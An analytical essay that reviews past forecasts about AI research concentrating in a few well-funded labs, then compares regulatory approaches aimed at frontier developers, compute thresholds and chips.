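Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded a small nonprofit that hoped to build a self-improving AI, debated whether a single project could improve its AI so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. Neither focused on universities, but they disagreed about computing power and about how many organizations would matter.

Hanson's *Engelbart as UberTool* discussed Douglas Engelbart, whose team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. The team built tools to help it build better tools, which is roughly what Yudkowsky expected an AI to do. Engelbart's team had a head start of many years, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community, and that a small team with a few big ideas will rarely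 get far ahead of everyone else.

The next day Hanson listed factors that decide how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. Unequal resources widen the gap, and so do wins that make the next win easier. Information leaks and shared standards narrow it. The list fits AI in 2026 quite well, since the labs with the most money lead while followers copy their methods within months, but a list of factors that push in both directions can fit almost any result. Hanson concluded that information had become leakier over the centuries, so dominance by one competitor was less likely.

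Yudkowsky thought algorithms mattered far more than hardware. He estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. He couldn't rule out a large agency with huge amounts of hardware, but did not expect one. By 2011 Hanson was arguing the opposite, that AI succeeds when "hardware costs fall enough to implement old methods more vigorously". A year later AlexNet did almost exactly that, running a type of network from the 1990s on two cheap graphics cards.

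That was the most accurate prediction in the debate, but it covers only half of the cause. Falling prices help everyone, including universities, and a graduate student could afford AlexNet's hardware. The leading work moved to companies because spending rose much faster than prices fell, which Hanson did not predict. He also admired Cyc, a project to type millions of facts into a computer by hand, which language models have far surpassed.

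Hanson expected improvements to spread through the whole economy, while Yudkowsky thought one project might make them alone. Today's handful of labs is somewhat closer to Yudkowsky's picture, but both were talking about an AI that transforms the economy, so Hanson could still turn out to be right. Yudkowsky was also partly right that a small group devoted to general AI could get ahead of larger institutions. He expected it to do so by needing little hardware, but OpenAI got ahead by getting a lot of it.

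### Experts and officials, 2014 to 2016

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in July 2014, six months after Google bought DeepMind. One chapter considers whether the leading project could get so far ahead that it could shape the future alone. Bostrom thought this quite possible, but left open whether the project would be a very large research program, a small group or even a lone hacker. His uncertainty was reasonable in 2014, but it gave readers no reason to expect that the cost of computing would decide who could take part.

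The Stanford-based One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence published its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, in September 2016. Its expert panel warned that AI could widen inequality if access to the technology, and to the computing power and data behind it, was unfairly distributed across society. The panel was right that these resources mattered, but it focused on who would benefit from AI and did not forecast who would be able to build it.

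In October 2016 the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report credited recent progress partly to more powerful computers and expected the private sector to be the main engine of further progress. It also warned that if competition made commercial labs more secretive, outsiders would find it harder to monitor AI. Both expectations came true. The report called for more federal money for basic research, on the assumption that companies would neglect it. It did not discuss the possibility that a few companies would get far ahead of the rest.

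*The Future of Computing Research* (Boules, Douglas and colleagues, 2016) gives a fuller account. It reports on a round table that the Computing Community Consortium, which represents American computing researchers, held with academics and companies. For every new computer science PhD who went into academia, two took company jobs, and companies were sometimes hiring entire research groups. Deep learning needed many processors and large datasets, and the companies that had these mostly kept them closed to academics. The three most valuable technology companies had a combined net income of more than $80 billion, roughly 100 times the budget of the federal directorate that funded most American computing research.

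Boules and colleagues' paper was an early and fairly specific warning. They also recommended finding ways to give all researchers access to advanced computing, about seven years before the NAIRR pilot began.

It was much less accurate about where the researchers were going. Boules and colleagues thought that investment in companies' own research labs "seems to be on the decline". Yahoo had just closed its lab, and they did not count Google as having a separate research effort that worked much with academics. They wrote that the future of Facebook's lab remained to be seen. Google already owned DeepMind and Google Brain, and its researchers published the transformer paper the next year. Boules and colleagues also wrote that the country could not depend on industry for fundamental research, but the transformer was fundamental research and came from industry. They seem to have overlooked the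 new corporate research groups because they were looking for successors to the famous laboratories of the past.

### What researchers told Sam Work

Official reports tend to be cautious, so anonymous interviews are a useful comparison. For the master's dissertation *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016), Work interviewed 12 machine-learning researchers in the United States, Canada and Britain between June and August 2016. Some worked at universities and some at companies, and several had moved between the two. The sample was small, and interviewees suggested other interviewees, so the group may have shared opinions, but they were describing a shift they were part of.

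Almost none of them worried that companies were taking too many researchers. Half pointed out that there weren't enough faculty jobs anyway. Most thought the hiring was part of a cycle, and that many people would return to universities when companies lost interest. One was sure that in a few years "things are going to go on the other way again".

They had good reason to think so. Government money for AI had dried up after the 1960s, and companies had abandoned the field after a boom in the 1980s. One interviewee had joined a company lab full of leading machine-learning researchers, and the company then laid off the whole group. Nobody could have been certain in 2016 that the next boom would pay for itself, but the forecast was wrong. Ten years later, companies are hiring more researchers than ever, and most of those who leave universities don't return.

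Two interviewees saw the shift more clearly than the others, though each saw only part of it. One compared AI to computer chip manufacturing, which had moved permanently from academia to companies, and said "AI is becoming that", but was not troubled by the prospect. Another gave the cause, saying that companies had data and computing infrastructure on a scale "you just can't build in academia".

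Hanson argued in 2008 that forecasters should rely on patterns that had held in the past. This approach worked well for his hardware forecasts. Most of Work's interviewees also relied on a well-established pattern, but it misled them. The chip industry was a better precedent than AI's earlier booms, because companies were beginning to earn money from machine learning in search and advertising. In 2016, though, it would have been hard to tell which precedent to choose.

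### OpenAI's emails

The most detailed record of what anyone expected comes from OpenAI's founders, whose emails became public because Musk sued the company in 2024. OpenAI published some of them that March to defend itself (OpenAI, 2024) and more in December (OpenAI, 2024). *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* arranges these by date together with messages from the court documents. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jury did not rule on the substance of the complaint, so the verdict doesn't settle whose account of the early years is right.

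The emails are good evidence of what their writers believed, because the writers didn't know what would happen next. But the emails aren't a neutral record. OpenAI chose what to put in its blog posts, several passages are blacked out, and one reader of the archive remarked that powerful people tend to settle delicate matters by phone. The writers also wanted things from each other. When Ilya Sutskever explained why the lab needed more computers, he was writing to Elon Musk, its best-known donor. He had reason to exaggerate the need but not to invent it, since Musk could check with his own advisers.

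#### Talent first, 2015 and 2016

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if someone was bound to build advanced AI, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In November Greg Brockman, another founder of OpenAI, was drafting its announcement, and Musk told him to promise much more than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook. They announced $1 billion in funding. OpenAI says the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others.

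OpenAI's founders expected Google to dominate and knew that money mattered, at least for appearances, but they thought the outcome would depend on talent. On launch day, Musk told the staff that other organizations had them "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin", and that OpenAI would win if it attracted the most talented people. Sutskever agreed in February 2016, writing that AI lacked key ideas and that ideas came from top people. He thought large computer clusters were worth having but played "a less important role".

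#### Sutskever changes his mind, 2017

In an email on June 12, 2017, Sutskever told Musk that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. This is the clearest early explanation of why universities would fall behind.

Sutskever wrote that a large cluster used to let researchers run many experiments at once but not make any one of them much bigger, because each had to fit on one machine. Google could try more ideas than a university lab, but the lab could still compete because it could train networks just as large. Then several groups worked out how to spread one experiment across hundreds of chips. An experiment could now be 100 times bigger and take about the same time, and the smallest cluster a lab needed to compete grew by a factor of 10 to 100.

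A month later he added that breakthroughs had usually come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of their ideas if they wait much longer for a result. If that is right, a lab with few chips can't catch up by training for longer. Facebook had just shown how to train an image model on 256 chips with almost no loss of efficiency. A job that took one chip ten days would take 256 chips about an hour, or the 256 chips could do a job 256 times as big in ten days. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 chips and Facebook's lab had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600, and he wanted 5,000.

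Sutskever made a specific causal argument, and events have supported it. He made it when the change had barely begun, in the year that company-only teams started to train most of the large models. He did not say what would become of universities, though the implication is fairly clear. He also expected that OpenAI would have to increase its hardware spending exponentially each year, and that with enough money it had a real chance of building general AI first.

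Sutskever's July 2017 email, which includes the passage about universities, also contains several predictions that failed. He wrote that within three years robotics should be "completely solved", AI should prove a long-standing open theorem and consistently win programming competitions, and there should be convincing chatbots. By July 2020 only the chatbots had arguably arrived, although AI later proved such theorems and won such competitions. He also thought that less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough for general AI, but OpenAI spent more than that on computing in 2025 alone.

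OpenAI's leaders also misjudged what would follow the shift. In July 2017 Brockman proposed that OpenAI stay a nonprofit until the end of the year, become a for-profit company with its own hardware in 2018, and become a government project at some unknown date. OpenAI created the for-profit company in 2019, without its own chips, and has not become a government project.

#### Google or nobody, 2018

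In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to lead AI work at Elon Musk's car company, Tesla, sent Musk a count of papers submitted to the ICLR conference. Google had 83 and the top American universities had 20 to 30 each. Karpathy argued that progress came mainly from computing power, data and infrastructure, while the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s. He thought OpenAI couldn't raise enough money to compete with Google, and that if it kept publishing its research, Google would copy it and apply it at a larger scale. He suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla and saw no other option that could "reach sustainable Google-scale capital within a decade".

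Musk wrote that without immediate and dramatic action, everyone but Google would be "consigned to irrelevance". In December 2018 he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant compared with DeepMind and Google at 0% unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. He said it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

Karpathy and Musk were right about the cause and about how few organizations could stay at the front, but wrong about which ones. Karpathy had described Google as an $800 billion company, and a little over eight years later, in May 2026, OpenAI was worth $852 billion (Associated Press, 2026). It is still uncertain whether the money is "sustainable", because OpenAI was losing heavily in the autumn of 2026. The copying also went the other way at first, when OpenAI adopted Google's transformer.

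Musk's 0% forecast is harder to judge because it assumed no dramatic change in OpenAI's execution and resources. Its resources did change dramatically, starting with $1 billion from Microsoft seven months later. But OpenAI did not need billions a year immediately, as he had claimed, since it trained GPT-3 with the help of that first investment.

Both men assumed that a lab had to belong to a rich company to use its money. Karpathy considered Apple and Amazon as parents for OpenAI and thought their cultures wouldn't fit. He didn't consider that a cloud company might buy a minority share and take much of the money back as payment for computing. There were hints of this at the time. In September 2016 Microsoft had offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million. In March 2018 Shivon Zilis, who kept Musk informed about the lab, told him that four or five large companies were interested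 in investing for a capped return, apparently just to get access.

Brockman came closest to the right answer. On the day Musk warned of irrelevance, Brockman replied that the best course was a major expansion of OpenAI. He wanted it to build its own AI hardware and a massive data center within three years, and said there was a "very large appetite" among investors. He was right that a new lab could raise the money and compete. He also wanted OpenAI to try its best to remain a nonprofit, and it remained one for another 14 months.

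A founder who predicts that his own lab will succeed can help make that happen, unlike an ordinary forecaster. Other founders made similar bets and lost. Vicarious, which set out in 2010 to build general AI and also had Musk as an investor, sold itself to Alphabet in 2022 for about $100 million. Nobody has published its emails. OpenAI's are public because the company became valuable enough to fight over, so they are a selected sample, much like famous old blog posts.

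#### What OpenAI told the public

OpenAI was less candid in public than in its emails, most of all about openness. In its December 2015 launch announcement, it promised to spread AI technology widely. Three weeks later, Sutskever wrote to the other founders that it would be "totally OK to not share the science" as AI got closer, and Musk replied "Yup". In the same email, Sutskever wrote that sharing everything was the right policy for now because it helped with recruiting.

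The public heard a version of this in April 2018, when OpenAI published its Charter. The draft that Altman sent to Musk said that OpenAI expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns, and that it would need "substantial resources" and had to be at the cutting edge to have any influence. It also raised concerns about a late race between developers, and promised that OpenAI would stop competing and help if a careful project got close to general AI first. The Charter told the public to expect a large, more secretive lab in competition with others, but it gave no numbers. The forecast about publishing came true. When OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4 in 2023, it cited competition as well as safety, though the Charter had not given competition as a reason to publish less.

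Sutskever's explanation of why academics could no longer compete stayed private until 2024. In 2017, a university president could have found plenty in public documents about professors leaving, but very little about how large a computing cluster had to be to compete.

### From AI and Compute to the scaling laws

In May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI calculated in *AI and Compute* that the computing power used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. They attributed this mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. They thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon. Theirs was the first public forecast to put computing power and spending together with a number that others could check, though they said little about which organizations would remain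 at the frontier.

Several people replied that the trend couldn't last. Ryan Carey, a safety researcher, wrote in July 2018 that the cost of the largest experiments was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, a pace that companies and governments could sustain for only 3.5 to 10 years. Filip Piekniewski, an AI researcher and blogger, went further and announced that an "AI winter" was well on its way because deep learning did not scale. Neil Thompson and colleagues wrote in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) that progress along current lines was becoming economically, technically and environmentally unsustainable.

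Carey was right about the rate. AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, so a 300,000-fold increase gives about 1.5 × 10^23 in late 2017. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months until July 2025, it would have grown another 170 million-fold, to about 2.6 × 10^31 FLOP, some 50,000 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. If Grok 4 cost $500 million to $1 billion, a run that size would have cost $25 trillion to $50 trillion at the same price per FLOP, which is in the range of a year's output of the American economy.

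But growth only slowed, and the doubling time is now about six months. Companies were willing to pay hundreds of millions of dollars for a single run, and the models improved enough to earn much of it back. The AI winter Piekniewski predicted did not come. Thompson and colleagues were too pessimistic about the years after 2020, though they may yet be right in the long run, since spending cannot grow faster than the economy forever.

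These critics mostly didn't conclude that rising costs would exclude most organizations long before training became unaffordable for everyone. A reader who believed Carey's figures should have expected universities to drop out first, then small companies, and finally all but the richest firms and the labs they backed.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published a short essay called *The Bitter Lesson* in March 2019. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use more computation beat methods based on human knowledge, "and by a large margin". His argument rested on the steadily falling price of computing, as Hanson's had in 2011, and he was advising researchers on which methods to choose. People now often cite the essay as a prediction of the present industry, but it doesn't mention that some researchers would be unable to afford the better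 methods.

Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum of the University of Massachusetts warned about the cost of AI research in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, published in June 2019. They calculated that one of their own language-processing papers had taken 4,789 training jobs, which would have cost between $103,000 and $350,000 in the cloud. Buying the chips would have cost about $145,000 plus electricity. They argued that leaving such research to companies would stifle creativity and give more funding to groups that already had it, and they recommended a publicly funded shared computing center. Their warning about cost was precise, but they were describing a gap that academics already felt and did not forecast how wide it would get. GPT-3 appeared within a year and was far beyond anything such a center would have trained.

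OpenAI's January 2020 paper on scaling laws did not address who could pay for larger models. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer, did so in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a May 2020 essay about GPT-3. Branwen argued that OpenAI, which had much less money and staff than Google's labs, was betting like a start-up on an idea those labs didn't believe in, namely that size alone would bring general abilities. On this account, Google's greater resources would not matter until it changed its mind. That is close to what happened over the next three years, and to what Mallaby later reported from inside DeepMind. But Branwen was writing after GPT-3 had appeared, so the essay is at least as much an explanation of OpenAI's lead as a prediction of it.

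By 2020 people were describing the loss to universities rather than forecasting it. In March, John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li, who directed Stanford HAI, called for a national research cloud because academics could not afford the computing they needed. Later that year, Ahmed and Wahed measured which universities had lost ground. Etchemendy and Li identified the problem and its cause correctly, and they had more success than the 2016 round table, since Congress ordered a task force on their idea within a year.

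### The Google memo of 2023

The most widely read forecast since ChatGPT predicted that AI development would stop being concentrated in a few labs. *We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI*, an internal document by a Google engineer that SemiAnalysis published in May 2023, argued that people outside the big labs were improving open models so quickly that neither Google nor OpenAI could keep a lasting advantage, or "moat". The engineer wrote that someone with a good laptop could now adapt a model in an evening, that volunteers were doing for $100 what Google struggled to do with $10 million, and that nobody would pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good.

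The engineer was writing for colleagues, so the memo was probably sincere. Its evidence was recent and rather thin. Meta's first Llama model had leaked in March, and within weeks hobbyists and students had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs to make chatbots that looked almost as good. In May, researchers at Berkeley reported in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that such models mostly copied ChatGPT's style and remained much worse at getting facts right. The engineer also assumed that someone would keep giving away expensive models for volunteers to adapt.

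The engineer was partly right about the size of the gap. The best open-weight models have stayed within months of the leaders, which few people would have guessed from the cost of training. But they come from well-funded companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, not from people with laptops. Customers also paid for restricted models, bringing OpenAI and Anthropic billions of dollars in revenue. The memo was wrong that the leading labs would lose their advantage, at least for the first three and a half years.

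Knowing more than outsiders does not always help insiders predict better, though the OpenAI emails might suggest it does. The engineer worked at one of the best-informed companies in the world and got the main point wrong, as Musk and Karpathy had about OpenAI's chances.

### The scores

In the table, "forecast" means the writer predicted the claim before it was obvious, and "partly" means the writer predicted some of it or left it as one possibility. "Named" means the writer described something already visible, and "missed" means the writer expected something else. A dash means no clear view.

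| Who | When | Work leaves universities | Computing and money are the cause | Few organizations remain | New labs rival large companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | 2008–2011 | – | partly | missed so far | – |
| Yudkowsky | 2008–2011 | – | missed | partly | partly |
| Bostrom | 2014 | – | – | partly | partly |
| Musk | December 2015, private | – | missed | – | forecast |
| Sutskever | February 2016, private | – | missed | – | – |
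| Stanford study | September 2016 | – | named | – | – |
| White House | October 2016 | partly | named | – | – |
| Boules and colleagues | 2016 | named | named | – | – |
| Most of Work's interviewees | 2016, anonymous | missed | – | – | – |
| Two other interviewees | 2016, anonymous | forecast (one) | named (the other) | – | – |
| Sutskever | June–July 2017, private | partly | forecast | – | forecast |
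| Karpathy | January 2018, private | named | forecast | forecast | missed |
| Musk | 2018, private | – | forecast | forecast | missed |
| Brockman | January 2018, private | – | forecast | – | forecast |
| OpenAI's Charter | April 2018 | – | partly | partly | partly |
| Amodei and Hernandez | May 2018 | – | forecast | – | – |
| Piekniewski | May 2018 | – | missed | – | – |
| Carey | July 2018 | – | partly | – | – |
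| Sutton | March 2019 | – | named | – | – |
| Strubell and colleagues | June 2019 | named | named | – | – |
| Scaling-laws paper | January 2020 | – | named | – | – |
| Etchemendy and Li | March 2020 | named | named | – | – |
| Branwen | May 2020 | – | named | – | partly |
| Thompson and colleagues | July 2020 | – | missed so far | – | – |
| Google engineer | 2023, leaked | – | missed | missed | missed |

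## Which point oversight should target: developers, chips or uses

Together, eight companies run all five frontier labs and own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Regulators would now have thousands of developers to deal with if volunteers had caught up with the big labs, as a Google engineer predicted in 2023. But other developers match the leaders' released models within months, and anyone can download many of these matching models. People who accept these facts still disagree about whether governments should regulate the developers, the largest models, the chips and data centers, or the ways people use AI.

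### Rules for the largest developers

Entity-based regulation applies to a company because of its own features, such as its revenue or research budget, regardless of which models it builds. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers, whereas most of the earlier debate was about regulating models or uses. A lab trains many models, may use some of them for months before release, and keeps their parameters on servers that thieves may target. A rule about finished models would cover little of how well the lab guards those parameters or what its staff let an unreleased model do.

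The gap in research spending makes it fairly easy to set a threshold for regulating AI companies. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion in 2025 on computing for research and training alone. Z.ai spent about $256 million on research computing and staff in the first half of that year, or roughly $500 million at a yearly rate, and MiniMax's yearly rate was about half of Z.ai's. A limit of either $1 billion or $3 billion a year would cover Anthropic and exempt the other two. But Z.ai's models were only months behind the best, so a spending test would miss some companies that closely follow those pushing the frontier forward.

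California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, but most of the duties fall only on those whose revenue passed $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and send the state a summary about every three months of the risks they see in using their own models internally. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about as much as Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The law therefore relies mostly on companies not wanting the public to see them break their own plans.

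The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 covered developers who had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, and exempted universities doing academic research. It also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law, including the $500 million revenue test. The act takes effect in January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident.

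The European Union's AI Act puts duties on whoever offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever the company is based. All providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those whose models took more than 10^25 FLOP to train must also test for large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue, which for Google would be more than $10 billion.

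### A voluntary framework with export controls behind it

The United States has no federal law of this kind. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a clearinghouse for software flaws and called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Just Security points out that the order set up no licensing scheme and could not lawfully have done so, because it relied on no existing statute. Courts would soon have blocked a permit system without one.

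On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to ban foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5, a ban that the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called "chaotic". Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models and could not restore them until July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the administration's framework as voluntary "in name only". The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and has not published it. According to Conner, outsiders still don't know, among other things, which models it covers or whether a company that joins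 can also share its models with foreign governments.

The two legal readings are compatible. The government has no general power to license models, but it has taken a product off the market for almost three weeks, and companies that saw this will probably cooperate. However, one forced withdrawal and one request are thin evidence for a whole system. A formal license would also protect companies better, because it would come with published criteria and a right of appeal. Governing this way, without licenses, works only in a concentrated industry. Officials could settle the terms for two releases by dealing with two companies, but could hardly have done so with several hundred.

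### Amodei's speed limit

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed much more demanding rules for the labs. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the labs, a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and government power over the pace of development. VandeHei and Allen (2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*) report that the speed limit would make a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training runs or releases. Amodei wants the wait because models that improve their successors could make progress too fast for anyone to check.

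Anthropic has already adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. One explanation for a wait so much shorter than 60 days is that a single lab can't stop for long without falling behind its competitors, which is Amodei's argument for a law. A cynic could say that the company would like its competitors to be delayed too. Both motives would lead to the same behavior, so the 14-day wait is weak evidence for either.

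Anthropic's lobbying looks worse than the essay. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that the company was circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. The essay is newer and goes further, but it is an outline, while a legislator could have introduced the draft as written. A stronger bill from Anthropic's lobbyists would be better evidence than the essay that the company's position has changed.

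Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Amodei thinks federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas and companies still liable for harm they cause through carelessness (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Mowshowitz strongly agrees with him on this point, though he thinks Anthropic's safety standards are badly inadequate.

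The plan had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). The other labs did not object to limits in general. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, and Demis Hassabis backed a call by Britain's prime minister for a global pact to keep AI under human control. But their proposals differed, and Congress has passed none of them. Only people inside a lab could check whether its staff were using a new model to build the next one. Inspectors could plausibly work in five labs but probably not in 50, so a speed limit of this kind would depend heavily on frontier development being concentrated in a few labs.

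### Where the compute thresholds came from

A compute threshold is a rule that applies to a model once its training takes more than a set number of FLOP. The two best-known thresholds date from late 2023. In October, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report on models above 10^26 FLOP, without explaining how the figure was chosen. In December, the EU's negotiators settled on 10^25, which the European Commission said would cover GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold and a fifth of the American one. The American rule would therefore apply only to the next generation of models. No one had shown that models become dangerous at either level.

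Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, but its training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations survives in California's SB 53. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a separate legal category for the most advanced systems is one of the few concrete proposals on which industry and government have mostly agreed. The term for these systems was "dual-use foundation models" in Biden's order and is "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" in the EU's AI Act.

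CSET sets out the case for using computing power as the trigger for oversight. Models trained with more compute are usually more capable than others of the same type, and regulators can define and measure compute fairly easily. Developers also know how much they will use before training starts, so the rule can apply in advance. A high threshold automatically exempts small developers. At $1.50 to $3.00 per H100-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs roughly $100 million to $200 million, and one of 10^25 a tenth of that. SB 53 therefore won't affect Harvard's professors, even though the university's revenue is well above the law's revenue threshold.

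*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that oversight based on training compute worked for a few years because progress came mainly from bigger initial training runs. Regulators could identify the leading developers by watching who bought scarce chips and energy, and scaling laws gave them a rough idea of what the next model would be able to do. These advantages weaken as progress comes from other sources, so the approach might stop working. Tech Policy Press describes three ways a developer can avoid a compute threshold: arranging its computation to stay below it, using more efficient methods, or adding abilities in post-training that takes little compute.

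Epoch AI's estimates support this. DeepSeek-V3.2 falls below the European threshold and Grok 4 above it, though the two scored almost the same. GPT-5 scored higher than both but falls below California's threshold. A fixed threshold also covers more models each year. GPT-4 was the only model above 10^25 when it came out in March 2023, and Epoch AI had found more than 30 by mid-2025. If DeepSeek's training runs grew fivefold a year from V3.2, like those of the leading labs, they would have passed 10^25 by about the summer of 2026 and would pass 10^26 near the end of 2027.

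Much of this criticism is weaker if the threshold only decides which companies the law covers. Under SB 53, a developer that has trained one model above 10^26 operations remains a frontier developer whatever it builds afterwards, so OpenAI stays covered even if GPT-5 falls below the threshold. Tech Policy Press similarly argues that regulators should use compute to decide which developers to examine, not to define risk, and should then test what the models can do, including after later changes.

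According to the Center for Data Innovation, the European Commission can amend its threshold without a new law, whereas SB 53 provides only for an annual review. The center wants Congress to direct CAISI, the government's AI testing body, to write a definition based on capabilities and update it as they change. But according to the Institute for Law & AI, flexible definitions have become riskier because American courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute and expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency to decide major questions. A numerical threshold written into a statute is crude and goes out of date, but a company would find it harder to challenge in court than an agency's judgment about which models seem dangerous.

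### Who falls under three of the rules

The table applies SB 53, the EU's heavier duties and the American framework to the kinds of developer that matter most. The American column is partly guesswork because the framework's criteria are secret.

| | SB 53, full duties | EU, duties above 10^25 FLOP | US pre-release framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five frontier labs | Yes, once they have trained a model above 10^26 | Yes, for models they offer in Europe | Apparently |
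| A Chinese lab with a model like DeepSeek-V3.2 | No, the model is 24 times too small | Not automatically, as it is 2.4 times too small | No |
| An American or European open-weight developer | Same tests as for a closed model | Same test as for a closed model | No |
| A start-up adapting another company's model | No, unless its revenue passes $500 million | Only if the changes take over a third of the original compute | Not known |
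| A model used only inside a lab | Yes | Mostly not | Not known |

The largest gap in these rules is their coverage of the strongest followers. Alibaba, with its huge retail business, has many times the revenue that California's law requires, but the law does not apply to it until it trains a large enough model. European law does reach Chinese companies that offer models there, and the Commission can impose the heavier duties on a smaller model because of its capabilities. But it would have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no office or assets in Europe, and a fine would not remove the model from the computers of people who have already downloaded it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the American framework leaves out open models. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen",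 models from Moonshot and Alibaba.

A future American law might not cover open-weight models either. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating them. Few rules therefore cover the best models available to someone who wants to remove the safeguards.

Small companies that build on other people's models also mostly escape the rules for frontier developers, which is usually what legislators intended. To become the legal developer of a modified model in Europe, a company would have to use a third of the computing power that went into the original. For an open model the size of GPT-4, that training run would cost $7 million to $14 million, far more than ordinary customization. If a start-up adapts a model to screen job applicants, the rules for frontier developers do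 not protect the applicants.

Models that stay inside a lab are another gap in oversight. The AI Act mostly takes effect when a company puts a model on the market, and purely internal use does not normally count. The American framework concerns access before release, so a model that nobody plans to release may fall outside it. SB 53 is the exception because it requires summaries of internal risks. VandeHei and Allen write that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely. They also report that unreleased Claude models found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards, though the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power.

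### Chips and data centers

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues set out the main argument for regulating hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Data and algorithms are files that anyone can copy, while chips are physical objects that officials can count, trace and withhold. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print their finest patterns. Most of the finished chips go to a handful of data center owners. Of all the targets for oversight, hardware involves the fewest companies and is the hardest to hide, since a big data center uses as much electricity as a city.

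Governments already use this power, mainly against China. The best evidence that it works comes from unnamed sources, who said Moonshot expected to need twice as long between major releases without foreign data centers. Amodei supports three more bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Mowshowitz. Biden's 2023 order also applied to hardware in the US, requiring companies to report any cluster that could perform 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s.

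Monitoring chips works better for detecting large training runs than small ones. A developer who wanted to perform 10^26 FLOP in three months would need about 32,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak, and a cloud company would notice a customer that large. Training DeepSeek-V3.2 over the same period would have taken only about 1,350 H100s, or roughly 0.01% of the AI chips running in the world at the end of 2025. Plenty of ordinary businesses rent that many. Chip oversight is therefore good at finding developers training at the frontier but nearly useless for finding those a few months behind. It also can't help with people who run finished open-weight models, since many of these models fit on a single server.

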